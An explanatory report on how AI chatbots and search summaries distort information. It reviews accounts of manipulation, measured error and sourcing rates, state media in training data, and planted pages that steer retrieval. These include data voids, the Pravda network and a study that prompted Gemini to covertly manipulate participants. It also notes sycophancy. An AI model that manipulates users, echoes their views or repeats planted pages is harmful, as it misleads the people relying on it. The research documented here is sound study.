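# Manipulation of Information by AI Systems and Trust in Algorithmic Outputs

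## What counts as manipulation when an AI system selects or writes information?

AI systems in feeds, search engines and chatbots choose, rank, summarise and write much of what people read online. Few people outside the companies that run these systems can see how they work. Researchers in this field ask what distorts information before it reaches readers, who (if anyone) is behind it, and whether readers trust the result as much as it deserves.

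The software either selects information or writes it. A ranking algorithm decides which existing posts or pages a person sees, and in what order, as in a social media feed or an ordinary list of search results. A language model, the core of every chatbot, learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. An AI answer is a language model's reply to a question. An AI summary is an AI answer that a search engine places above its ordinary results, as Google does with AI Overviews.

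A ranking algorithm can distort information only through what it promotes or demotes, since other people wrote each item. A language model can also get the content itself wrong. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, points out that a page of links prompts people to open several and compare them, while a chatbot condenses that work into a single answer. If hardly any information exists on a subject, a list of links makes the gap obvious, whereas a chatbot, as Popular Science notes, is more likely to produce some kind of answer anyway.

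### From question to answer

Suppose a chemical plant leaks into a river. A week later a resident of the town downstream asks a chatbot with web access whether the tap water is safe.

Much of what shapes the reply was in place before the leak. The developer chose the training text, from which the model learned to predict the next word. Anyone who has published on the open web may have contributed to it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn that models seem to learn manipulative as well as persuasive habits from internet text. The developer then adjusted the model's behaviour through post-training, often using people's ratings of its replies. Bailey describes a side effect called sycophancy, in which models tuned this way tend to echo the user's stated views. A resident who writes "the water's fine, isn't it?" may therefore get a more soothing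 reply than a worried neighbour. Neither resident can see the training text or the ratings.

The next step is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator (the company running the chatbot, which may not be its developer) gives the model before each conversation. Users usually do not see it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used the system prompt to give Gemini 3 Pro the covert goal of arguing for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. Some prompts also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, the model manipulated when prompted to, and it shifted both beliefs and behaviour.

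The leak is too recent for the training data, so the answer depends on retrieval, which means fetching web pages when the question is asked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that ChatGPT may choose whether to search and that an employer's settings can restrict searching. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that when ChatGPT does search, it typically rewrites the question into one or more narrower queries for outside search providers. Fortune (2024) reported that Bing was one of those providers and that OpenAI had not named the others. Search companies can therefore affect the answer, and so can anyone who publishes a page about the leak, including the plant's owner. A week-old local story may well be a data void, a subject with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate.

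The system selects some of the pages it finds to draw on. According to Popular Science, a site's prominence in Google or Bing only partly determines the selection, and a little-known site can be chosen over a more prominent one because its text fits the question better. That presumably rewards anyone who writes a page to match the question. AI companies do not fully explain how their systems select pages, and the resident sees at most the pages that the answer cites.

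The model then writes the reply. In doing so, it can shorten "no contamination at two of nine sites" to "tests found no contamination" and fill gaps with fragments of its training data. The resident cannot tell from the reply what the model left out.

The company's designers decide how an answer and its sources are displayed. ChatGPT puts cited pages behind a Sources button, when one is available. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to check that the cited page supports the answer. However, a page can fully support a claim that is false. Bailey adds that people extend to an answer the trust they already have in the search engine or email program where it appears.

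### Error, bias, persuasion and manipulation

An error is a false statement, whatever its cause. Bias is a consistent lean in one direction, which can occur without any false statements. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a news channel that constantly reports real crimes by members of one group, implying that the group is unusually criminal without saying so.

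Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation, but a guilt trip can also manipulate someone without saying anything untrue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that harmful manipulation is difficult to separate from legitimate influence.

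Akbulut and colleagues also separate two harms. The first is in the process: manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it is an attempt to get around their reasoning. The second is in the outcome, and occurs only if the manipulation works and the change is bad for the person. The distinction matters for measurement because how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much participants changed their minds. Counting tactics in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether anyone was persuaded.

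### Rival accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum offer a popular version of the bypassing idea, defining manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they say its deeper harm is the loss of individual autonomy. The definition seems to suit chatbots, because much of the path described above is invisible. But Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives good counterexamples in which the influence isn't hidden. House buyers may know why the estate agent has filled the kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies, and customers notice when a cancellation process is deliberately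 exhausting. Klenk also objects that the definition shifts the burden onto victims to end the manipulation by spotting it.

Accounts that define manipulation as trickery fit scams and flattering lies. Robert Noggle's early version defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, for instance by provoking fear out of proportion to the danger. This definition excludes nagging and peer pressure. Accounts that define manipulation as pressure include them but exclude trickery. Some philosophers conclude that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will work, and that manipulation is a cluster of loosely similar cases.

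Technical researchers have tended to combine the accounts. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2021) count an AI system's message as manipulative if the human's response benefits the system and resulted from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure. They concede that this may be too broad. Klenk objects that a designer given such a list would not know which kind of manipulation to design against.

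Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives are the most concrete. They can be identified with a diagram that traces how the system's actions affect the score it earns in training. If a path to a higher score runs through the user's beliefs or habits, the system has an incentive to change them. A video recommender scored on total viewing over months has this incentive, because a user who forms a habit keeps watching. Having the incentive does not prove that the system acts on it.

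### Does manipulation require intent?

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as requiring that the manipulator intentionally influence the other person's attitudes. This requirement excludes honest mistakes and identifies someone to blame. Marcia Baron thinks it is too strict even for people. In her view, a person manipulates someone if they aim to get that person to do what they want and are reckless about the means.

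It is harder to decide what counts as manipulation when software selects the tactic. For example, a program might test many versions of a web page and automatically keep the one that sells most. That version may contain wording that shames people who decline an offer. No one chose that tactic, though anyone who had chosen it would plainly be a manipulator.

People who say that algorithms manipulate us may be speaking loosely and mean that the designers do, a reading that Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) considers. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes inferring intention from the designers, the product's purpose, the user, or foreseeable effects. Tracing manipulation back to humans works less well as systems come to act in ways that their makers did not plan.

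Another response defines intent in a way that doesn't require a mind. Ward and colleagues, whose definition *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises, test whether a system intended an outcome by considering what would happen if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. Suppose a recommender promotes alarming posts, which keep people scrolling. If a calmer policy would score equally well once the scrolling was guaranteed, the recommender caused the scrolling intentionally. The test is clear in theory but hard to apply, because outsiders rarely know what a system is optimising or how it would behave in a situation that never occurs.

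Klenk argues that manipulation requires a purpose but not an intent to manipulate, so pure accidents do not count. On his view, influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and the means were not chosen to reveal reasons to the person. A "watch next video" button qualifies if its function is to keep people watching, even if nobody involved intended to manipulate anyone.

Tarsney goes further and looks only at effects. He compares the reader's beliefs and choices with those she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has all the relevant public information and enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs away from that standard, and manipulative if it does the same to her choices. Suppose the resident puts the chance of unsafe water at 40%, and would put it at 60% after reading everything. An answer that lowers her estimate to 20% is deceptive.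 An answer that scares her into raising it to 90% is also deceptive, because it leaves her 30 points from 60%, when she started only 20 points away. The advantage of this test is that evaluators don't have to determine what the system believes or intends, or what is true. However, Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model this way would take thousands of hours of human work.

### One false sentence, three origins

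Suppose a resident asks a chatbot about a leak at a local plant, and it falsely replies that tests found no contamination in the town's water. The model may have confused this leak with an older one. Or the plant's owner may have published a page of invented test results, which the chatbot repeated. Or the chatbot's operator may have a stake in the plant and have written the claim into the system prompt.

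| Account | Accident | Planted page | Operator's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to trick (Noggle) | Not manipulation | Manipulation by the plant's owner | Manipulation by the operator |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Not manipulation, unless tuning for approval or attention produced the sentence | Manipulation by the plant's owner | Manipulation by the operator |
| Effect on the reader (Tarsney) | Deceptive, and manipulative if she drinks the water as a result | The same | The same |

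The accounts disagree only about the accident, and they do so partly because they disagree about what the word "manipulation" is for. Someone who wants to protect the resident has reason to prefer Tarsney's standard, because the water is equally dangerous in all three versions. Someone assigning blame needs to know where the sentence came from, which she cannot tell from the screen. It seems best to ask separately what the answer does to readers, how it does it, and who intended that effect. Legislators have written their own definitions, which need not follow any of these accounts.

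### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's stated belief that a source is dependable. Reliance is accepting or acting on information from the source, whatever the person says about its dependability. People can rely on a source they do not trust. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, imagines a slapdash tax adviser whose boss audits all his work, so that a client has good reason to use him despite having no reason to trust him.

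Trustworthiness is a property of the source, and Pritchard sets a demanding standard for it. We trust people to be honest with us, but we trust objects only to work. He argues that AI cannot earn the first kind of trust, because a trustworthy informant presents what it believes, and current systems do not understand their own output well enough to believe it. Some researchers dispute that premise, as he acknowledges, but his other argument does not depend on it. A parachute that opens 99% of the time but comes close to failing on every jump is statistically reliable, yet we should not trust it. He thinks AI answers are similar because they are usually right but could easily be wrong in surprising places. Taking them on trust therefore does not give us knowledge, although checking them can.

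That is a demanding test. A modest error rate is acceptable when someone is choosing a restaurant, but not when they are deciding what to put in a baby's bottle. Most readers need to know how often a source is wrong on their kind of question and how much harm a mistake could do.

Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a source and how often it is right. Even when the two match overall, people can still accept the wrong answers. If a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 answers right and a reader accepts 90 at random, she will on average accept nine false answers and reject nine true ones. She does better if she can tell which questions the chatbot handles badly and checks those answers.

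The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the erosion of public trust in information systems among the possible harms of AI manipulation. Whether a loss of trust is harmful depends on how accurate the distrusted source is. A resident is better off if she stops believing a chatbot that misinformed her about her water, but she loses a source she needs if she also stops believing the laboratory that tested it properly. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using a survey that records only declining trust. They also need separate evidence of how accurate each source was.

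## How often do AI answers misstate the facts or their sources?

An AI answer can mislead people even when nobody has interfered with it and the company running the system wants it to be right. Researchers measure how often this happens by checking whether an answer's claims are true. Some also check source support, meaning whether the pages an answer cites back its claims. An answer can pass either check and fail the other.

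When ChatGPT wrote a voter guide for an address in Burke County, Georgia, it put the county in the wrong congressional district. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Washington Post reporters Schaul and Duncan (2026) traced the mistake to a small website, much of it AI-generated, that listed the same wrong district, so the answer matched its source even though it was false.

An answer can also be correct without being supported by the sources it cites. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a republished New York Times article, describes an AI summary that said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. One of the summary's three links led to a Facebook page that didn't give an opening date. If the summary had said 1986 and cited only that page, it would have been correct, but readers could not have confirmed the date by following the link.

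Finally, an answer can mislead by omission. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, a Belgian broadcaster asked Google's Gemini how long Vladimir Putin had been president. Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The journalist who graded the answer objected that these sites leave out the two constitutional changes that kept him in office. Omissions are hard to count because a fact-checker might find no errors in such an answer, and graders have to decide what the reader needed to know.

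### News answers graded by journalists

For the EBU study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages in late May and early June 2025. They used 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source lacks). For each criterion, they recorded no issue, some issues, a significant issue, or "don't know".

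The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and an issue of some kind in 81%. Significant sourcing issues were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The 45% includes answers with only sourcing or context problems, so it is not the share of answers that were false. The 20% for accuracy includes misquotations as well as factual errors.

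Overall, Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. On accuracy, all four had significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers. The gap came mostly from sourcing, where Gemini had significant issues in 72% of answers and no other assistant exceeded 24%. Gemini often wrote phrases like "according to CBC News" and then linked to a different outlet or to nothing.

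The test may have encouraged this. The broadcasters began their questions by asking for answers based on their material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini claimed to use that material without doing so. People who ask without naming a source might see the problem less often.

Many of the factual errors involved outdated information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity included two quotes that the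 BBC could not find anywhere.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. One explanation, from OpenAI researchers cited by the EBU, is that training and testing reward models for guessing, because a guess sometimes scores a point and "I don't know" never does.

The graders knew the subject well, but they worked for broadcasters that compete with AI answers for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. This is a reason to treat borderline grades with some caution, but not to doubt clear errors such as naming the wrong pope.

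The study also gives some evidence of improvement. Among answers the BBC graded, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. Gemini's accuracy improved the most, while ChatGPT's and Perplexity's did not. The comparison is rough because the first round used business or paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones.

Newer systems do well on easier tests. In February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about news published the same day. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, many scored over 90% when the questions were multiple-choice. The best systems' scores fell by more than a tenth when they had to answer in their own words, which is how people normally use chatbots. Most errors arose in retrieval, not in reasoning about the retrieved pages.

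### Do the links under Google's AI summaries back them up?

Google shows AI summaries in some search results, so people see them without choosing to open a chatbot. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery of Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got a summary for 13.7% of them. Searches worded as questions produced a summary 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest. Summaries appeared for 7.5% of politics searches and 26.6% of health searches. Google does not publish its rules for when a summary appears.

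Google's AI summaries cited fairly credible sites, which averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary results on the same page. The summaries also relied much less on social media and other user-generated content. Nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so Google seems to choose sources for summaries differently from how it ranks pages. At least half of the cited pages carried advertising, and their publishers lose income when readers stop at the summary.

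The researchers used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

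About 89% of individual claims were supported, but only 41.9% of the summaries had support for every claim, so about 58% contained at least one unsupported claim. The share of fully supported summaries is much lower because a summary made about 13 claims on average. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, only about 22% of 13-claim summaries would have none (0.89 multiplied by itself 13 times). The actual share is nearly twice that, which suggests that unsupported claims are concentrated in some summaries.

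The true rate is probably below 11%. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, so they counted a claim as unsupported if the only evidence for it was in, say, a YouTube video. The rate would fall to 5.3% if those sites supported every claim they might have supported. Claims about weather forecasts and school closures also inflated the count, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

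The cited pages supported claims about health most often, at 94.8%. Across the whole sample, the quality of the sources had almost no relationship with how faithfully the summaries reflected them (correlation 0.045), so better sources alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues tested only whether the cited pages supported the claims, not whether the claims were true.

### The Oumi test and Google's objections

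Oumi, a startup that builds models for checking AI output, tested Google's AI search summaries at the request of The New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. The summaries answered 85% correctly in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% correctly in February 2026, when they ran on Gemini 3.

Source support got worse over the same period. The Times reported that the share of correct answers whose links did not fully back them up rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), instead presents these figures as shares of all 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds, including those that Google got wrong. Among correct answers only, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. The sample is small, but the change is too large to put down to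 chance. In a larger sample of 1,609 answers from February, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

Oumi found that a third of individual claims were unsupported, three times the rate Xu and colleagues found. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Google's links usually point to a specific passage, and Oumi checked claims against that passage, while Xu and colleagues checked them against the whole page. A claim whose evidence appears three paragraphs below the linked passage would fail Oumi's test but pass Xu and colleagues'. Webb concedes that Google's system may use text outside the linked passages. Xu and colleagues' figure therefore seems the better guide to whether a cited page supports a claim, while Oumi's seems the better guide to whether readers would find that support in the linked passage.

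Google said the Oumi study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google built. That reasonably answers the complaint about errors, but not the one about realism. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that SimpleQA is hard by design, because it consists of questions that at least one AI model had already failed.

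The Decoder also notes that Oumi did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results. In one case they clearly would have. The Times describes a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and got a summary saying there were no credible reports of his death. Directly below it was a newspaper headline about the death. In another case Google's summary linked to a hall of fame's website that listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. A reader could have corrected that error with one click.

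### "Tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour

The Times also reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share of searches with a summary × share of summaries that are wrong

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. Five trillion a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. The 51 million figure is based on the assumption that every search produces a summary.

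Many searches don't produce an AI summary. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports summaries for 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries, but for only 8.1% of trending ones. The table keeps Oumi's 9% error rate and changes only the share of searches with a summary.

| Share of searches with a summary | Where the share comes from | Wrong summaries per hour |
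|---|---|---|
| 100% | Implied by the published figure | 51 million |
| 51.5% | Real users' queries, Grossman and colleagues | 26 million |
| 13.7% | Trending searches, Xu and colleagues | 7 million |
| 8.1% | Trending searches, Grossman and colleagues | 4 million |

Trending searches don't represent all searches well. For example, more than half of those that Xu and colleagues ran were about sport. The 51.5% figure is the best of these estimates, and using it cuts the total roughly in half. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a lower estimate of up to 225 billion wrong summaries a year, which matches the assumption that half of all searches show a summary.

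The error rate is the weaker assumption because the calculation takes a rate from deliberately difficult questions and applies it to everything people type into Google, including searches for the name of a shop or website. If half of searches produce a summary, a real error rate under about 3.5% would bring the total below 10 million an hour. The real rate could also be higher than 9%, because Oumi marked a summary correct if it answered the question correctly, even if other details were wrong. "Millions an hour" is plausible, but "tens of millions" depends on an error rate that nobody has measured for ordinary searches.

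### Election questions in 2026

In May 2026 Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok using 3,136 prompts about news, politics and consumer topics. It reported that 90% of the answers about elections were flawed. That figure combines factual errors, clear partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled media, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. Nearly 36% of election answers, and nearly 52% of Grok's, contained factual errors, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Star as *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

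Across all topics, Forum AI found at least one factual error in about 30% of answers. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Many of the errors were small, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars. Others were less trivial, such as when Claude attributed two quotes from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, which is further evidence that good sources do not guarantee an accurate answer.

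Forum AI graded the answers with AI judges, which agreed with its human experts 86% of the time. ChatGPT's 9% error rate is smaller than the judges' 14% disagreement rate, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude is wide enough that it is probably real. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded by asking to review the underlying data.

Forum AI said it would keep adding questions and model versions. The later results from that autumn come from other groups that asked different questions. The largest is from Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that collected more than 150,000 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date. In 5.9%,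 the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten, a ranking similar to Forum AI's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) recounts an example from an NPR report in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings that NPR reported. For the same voting questions, 32% of attempts in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English.

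The chatbot error rates of 36% in May and 14% in October measure different things, so they don't show that chatbots improved. Forum AI's May figure counts any factual error in answers on a wide range of election topics, while the October figure covers only the practicalities of voting, and the two groups tested different services. States United's *AI and Elections*, another study from before the midterms, found that accuracy was improving, but that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions.

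The Washington Post's test shows why incompleteness matters when comparing error rates. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county, and collected more than 3,000. Of these guides, 48% did not name the address's congressional district. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one, or about 11% of all the guides. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode (its chat-style search) made the fewest such errors, but only because they usually named no district. A test that counted only false statements would rank those three highest, although their users would still not know which House candidates they could vote for.

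## Can outsiders change what AI systems say by changing what they read?

Governments, companies and private individuals can influence someone else's chatbot by publishing text that it may read. Some of that text ends up in the training data of later models, where it can affect answers to many questions for as long as people use those models. If a chatbot looks up pages when it answers, a single page can change an answer within days, but only for questions that lead the chatbot to that page.

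### Chinese state media in the training data

The most detailed evidence on training data comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026). They argue that a government that controls its country's media also shapes much of the text from which models learn about that country, and they support this with six linked studies, five of them about China.

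The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from the web archive Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion, overlapped so heavily with a state-coordinated article that copying was the likely explanation. The share was much higher in political text, reaching 24% for one of the leaders or institutions they searched for.

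Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites that had repeated the state's wording, so a developer could not remove most of the matching documents by blocking official sources.

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the politics site Good Authority, reports that this material was 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio is somewhat unfair to Wikipedia, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only the pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copies of Wikipedia's text, the ratio fell to 12.

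OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised state text. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the state's text, but it does not show that the text affected their answers about politics.

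The third study tested that directly, using Llama 2, a model from Meta that anyone can download and train further. Llama 2's original training data contained very little Chinese. The researchers trained copies of it on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same period, or on ordinary Chinese web text. They asked the copies 144 questions in Chinese about China, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. A score of 50% would mean no change.

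After only 6,400 scripted articles, the score was almost 80%. The other two kinds of text raised it less, which suggests that the scripts had an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web text both answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

This is the only one of the six studies that shows state text causing a change in a model's answers. But 6,400 articles might not be enough to change ChatGPT. The Llama copies had little other Chinese text in their training to dilute the articles, and the articles came last, when training tends to have more influence. The researchers say they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

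### The same question in two languages

The effect in the Llama experiment was strongest for questions in Chinese and weaker in languages that share less of their writing system with Chinese, although English answers changed too. If commercial models were trained on the same sort of text, their answers should also be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which was which, then asked them to pick the more favourable one. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time when the subject was China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was not. When AI models judged the answers, the gap was larger for larger models, with figures of 88.2% for Claude Opus and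 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The fifth study found the same pattern using questions real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The researchers controlled the language of the question, so these comparisons show that language changed the answer, but not why. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English for reasons unrelated to propaganda, and a model would learn from their writing too. The Llama results make state influence the more plausible explanation, but it remains an inference.

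The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less free a country's press was, the more the models favoured its government when answering in the national language instead of English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference or a slight one in the other direction. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom have other things in common that could explain it. However, the pattern did not extend to questions about the US or China asked in the same languages, so the models were not just more positive in those languages. The pattern also held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison.

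By the time the paper came out, companies had retired most of the models it tested, so the team repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country study on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

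According to the team's *Cross-National Audit*, the rerun left out questions that a model refused to answer, whereas the original study graded refusals like any other reply. This difference matters most for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused about a third of the questions. A small gap between languages does not prove that a model is neutral. *Cross-Model Audit* explains that DeepSeek's gap is small because it favours China in both languages. A developer could also hide its model's gap by translating every question into English first, but this would not remove any of the underlying influence.

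Messing also reports that newer models memorise far more state text. Some of that increase may come from changes to the test. *Memorization Evidence* says the team explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without comment and gave them room for longer replies, but reused the older models' original replies. The team did not repeat the training experiment on the newest models, so the causal evidence still comes from Llama 2 and a replication on Llama 3.1.

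The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence AI, and China's scripts were meant for newspaper readers. But state outlets do not depend on subscribers, so they can leave their articles free for anyone to copy. Commercial publishers charge for access, and some are suing AI companies for using their work. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the same imbalance in retrieval. Chatbots often send readers to state media because many prominent Western news sites have paywalls or block AI companies' crawlers.

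### Planting a page in a data void

Retrieval is easiest to influence on subjects that few reliable sources cover. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd call these gaps data voids, and documented how people exploited them in ordinary search engines. A void can open when news breaks, before reporters have published anything reliable. People can also create one by inventing a term and encouraging others to look it up.

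*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks a chatbot whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for children. The product is a hoax, and the only pages that mention it come from the people selling it. A chatbot can turn those pages into a confident answer with citations.

To see how often this works, Guerra and colleagues found or constructed 56 data voids and published one page for each. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects, and the planted page appeared in 31% of the tests, nearly always as a cited source. Excluding the pages that were hardest for search engines to find raised the rate to 42%. Asking in a sceptical tone lowered the rate only slightly, and they found no large difference between the three services.

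The chatbots gave a warning in only 26.8% of the cases in which they cited or used a planted page. The 31% figure includes those warned cases, and roughly 22% of all tests produced an answer that drew on the page without a warning. The experiment began with a user already asking about the planted subject, whereas a real campaign would first have to get people interested in it. The study did not measure whether people believed the answers.

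*The SMeL Test (2025)* illustrates part of the problem. In its tests, models could correctly say which sources were more reliable but still accepted claims from the worst ones, even after being told to ignore them. AI search also draws on slightly more obscure sites than ordinary search does. A study by Kirsten and colleagues, summarised by infoDOCKET (2025), found that about a third of the sites used by Google's AI Overviews and a GPT search tool were among the 1,000 most visited, compared with 38% for ordinary results.

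### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through planted pages is the Russian Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a group that tracks disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. The group thinks the network is aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, had described that strategy at a conference there and said that promoting Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

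The network's pages have also spread to places where AI systems may find them indirectly. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst report finding links to the pages on Wikipedia, in the notes that users add to posts on X, and in chatbot answers. Removing a link from Wikipedia does not remove it from copies that AI companies have already collected.

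In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on claims that the network had spread. Militarnyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of their responses and gave no answer in 18.22%. They refuted the claims in the remaining 48% or so. NewsGuard took this as evidence of "LLM grooming", meaning that the network was flooding the web to influence language models.

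Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute this. They point out that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its grading rules. They also say NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

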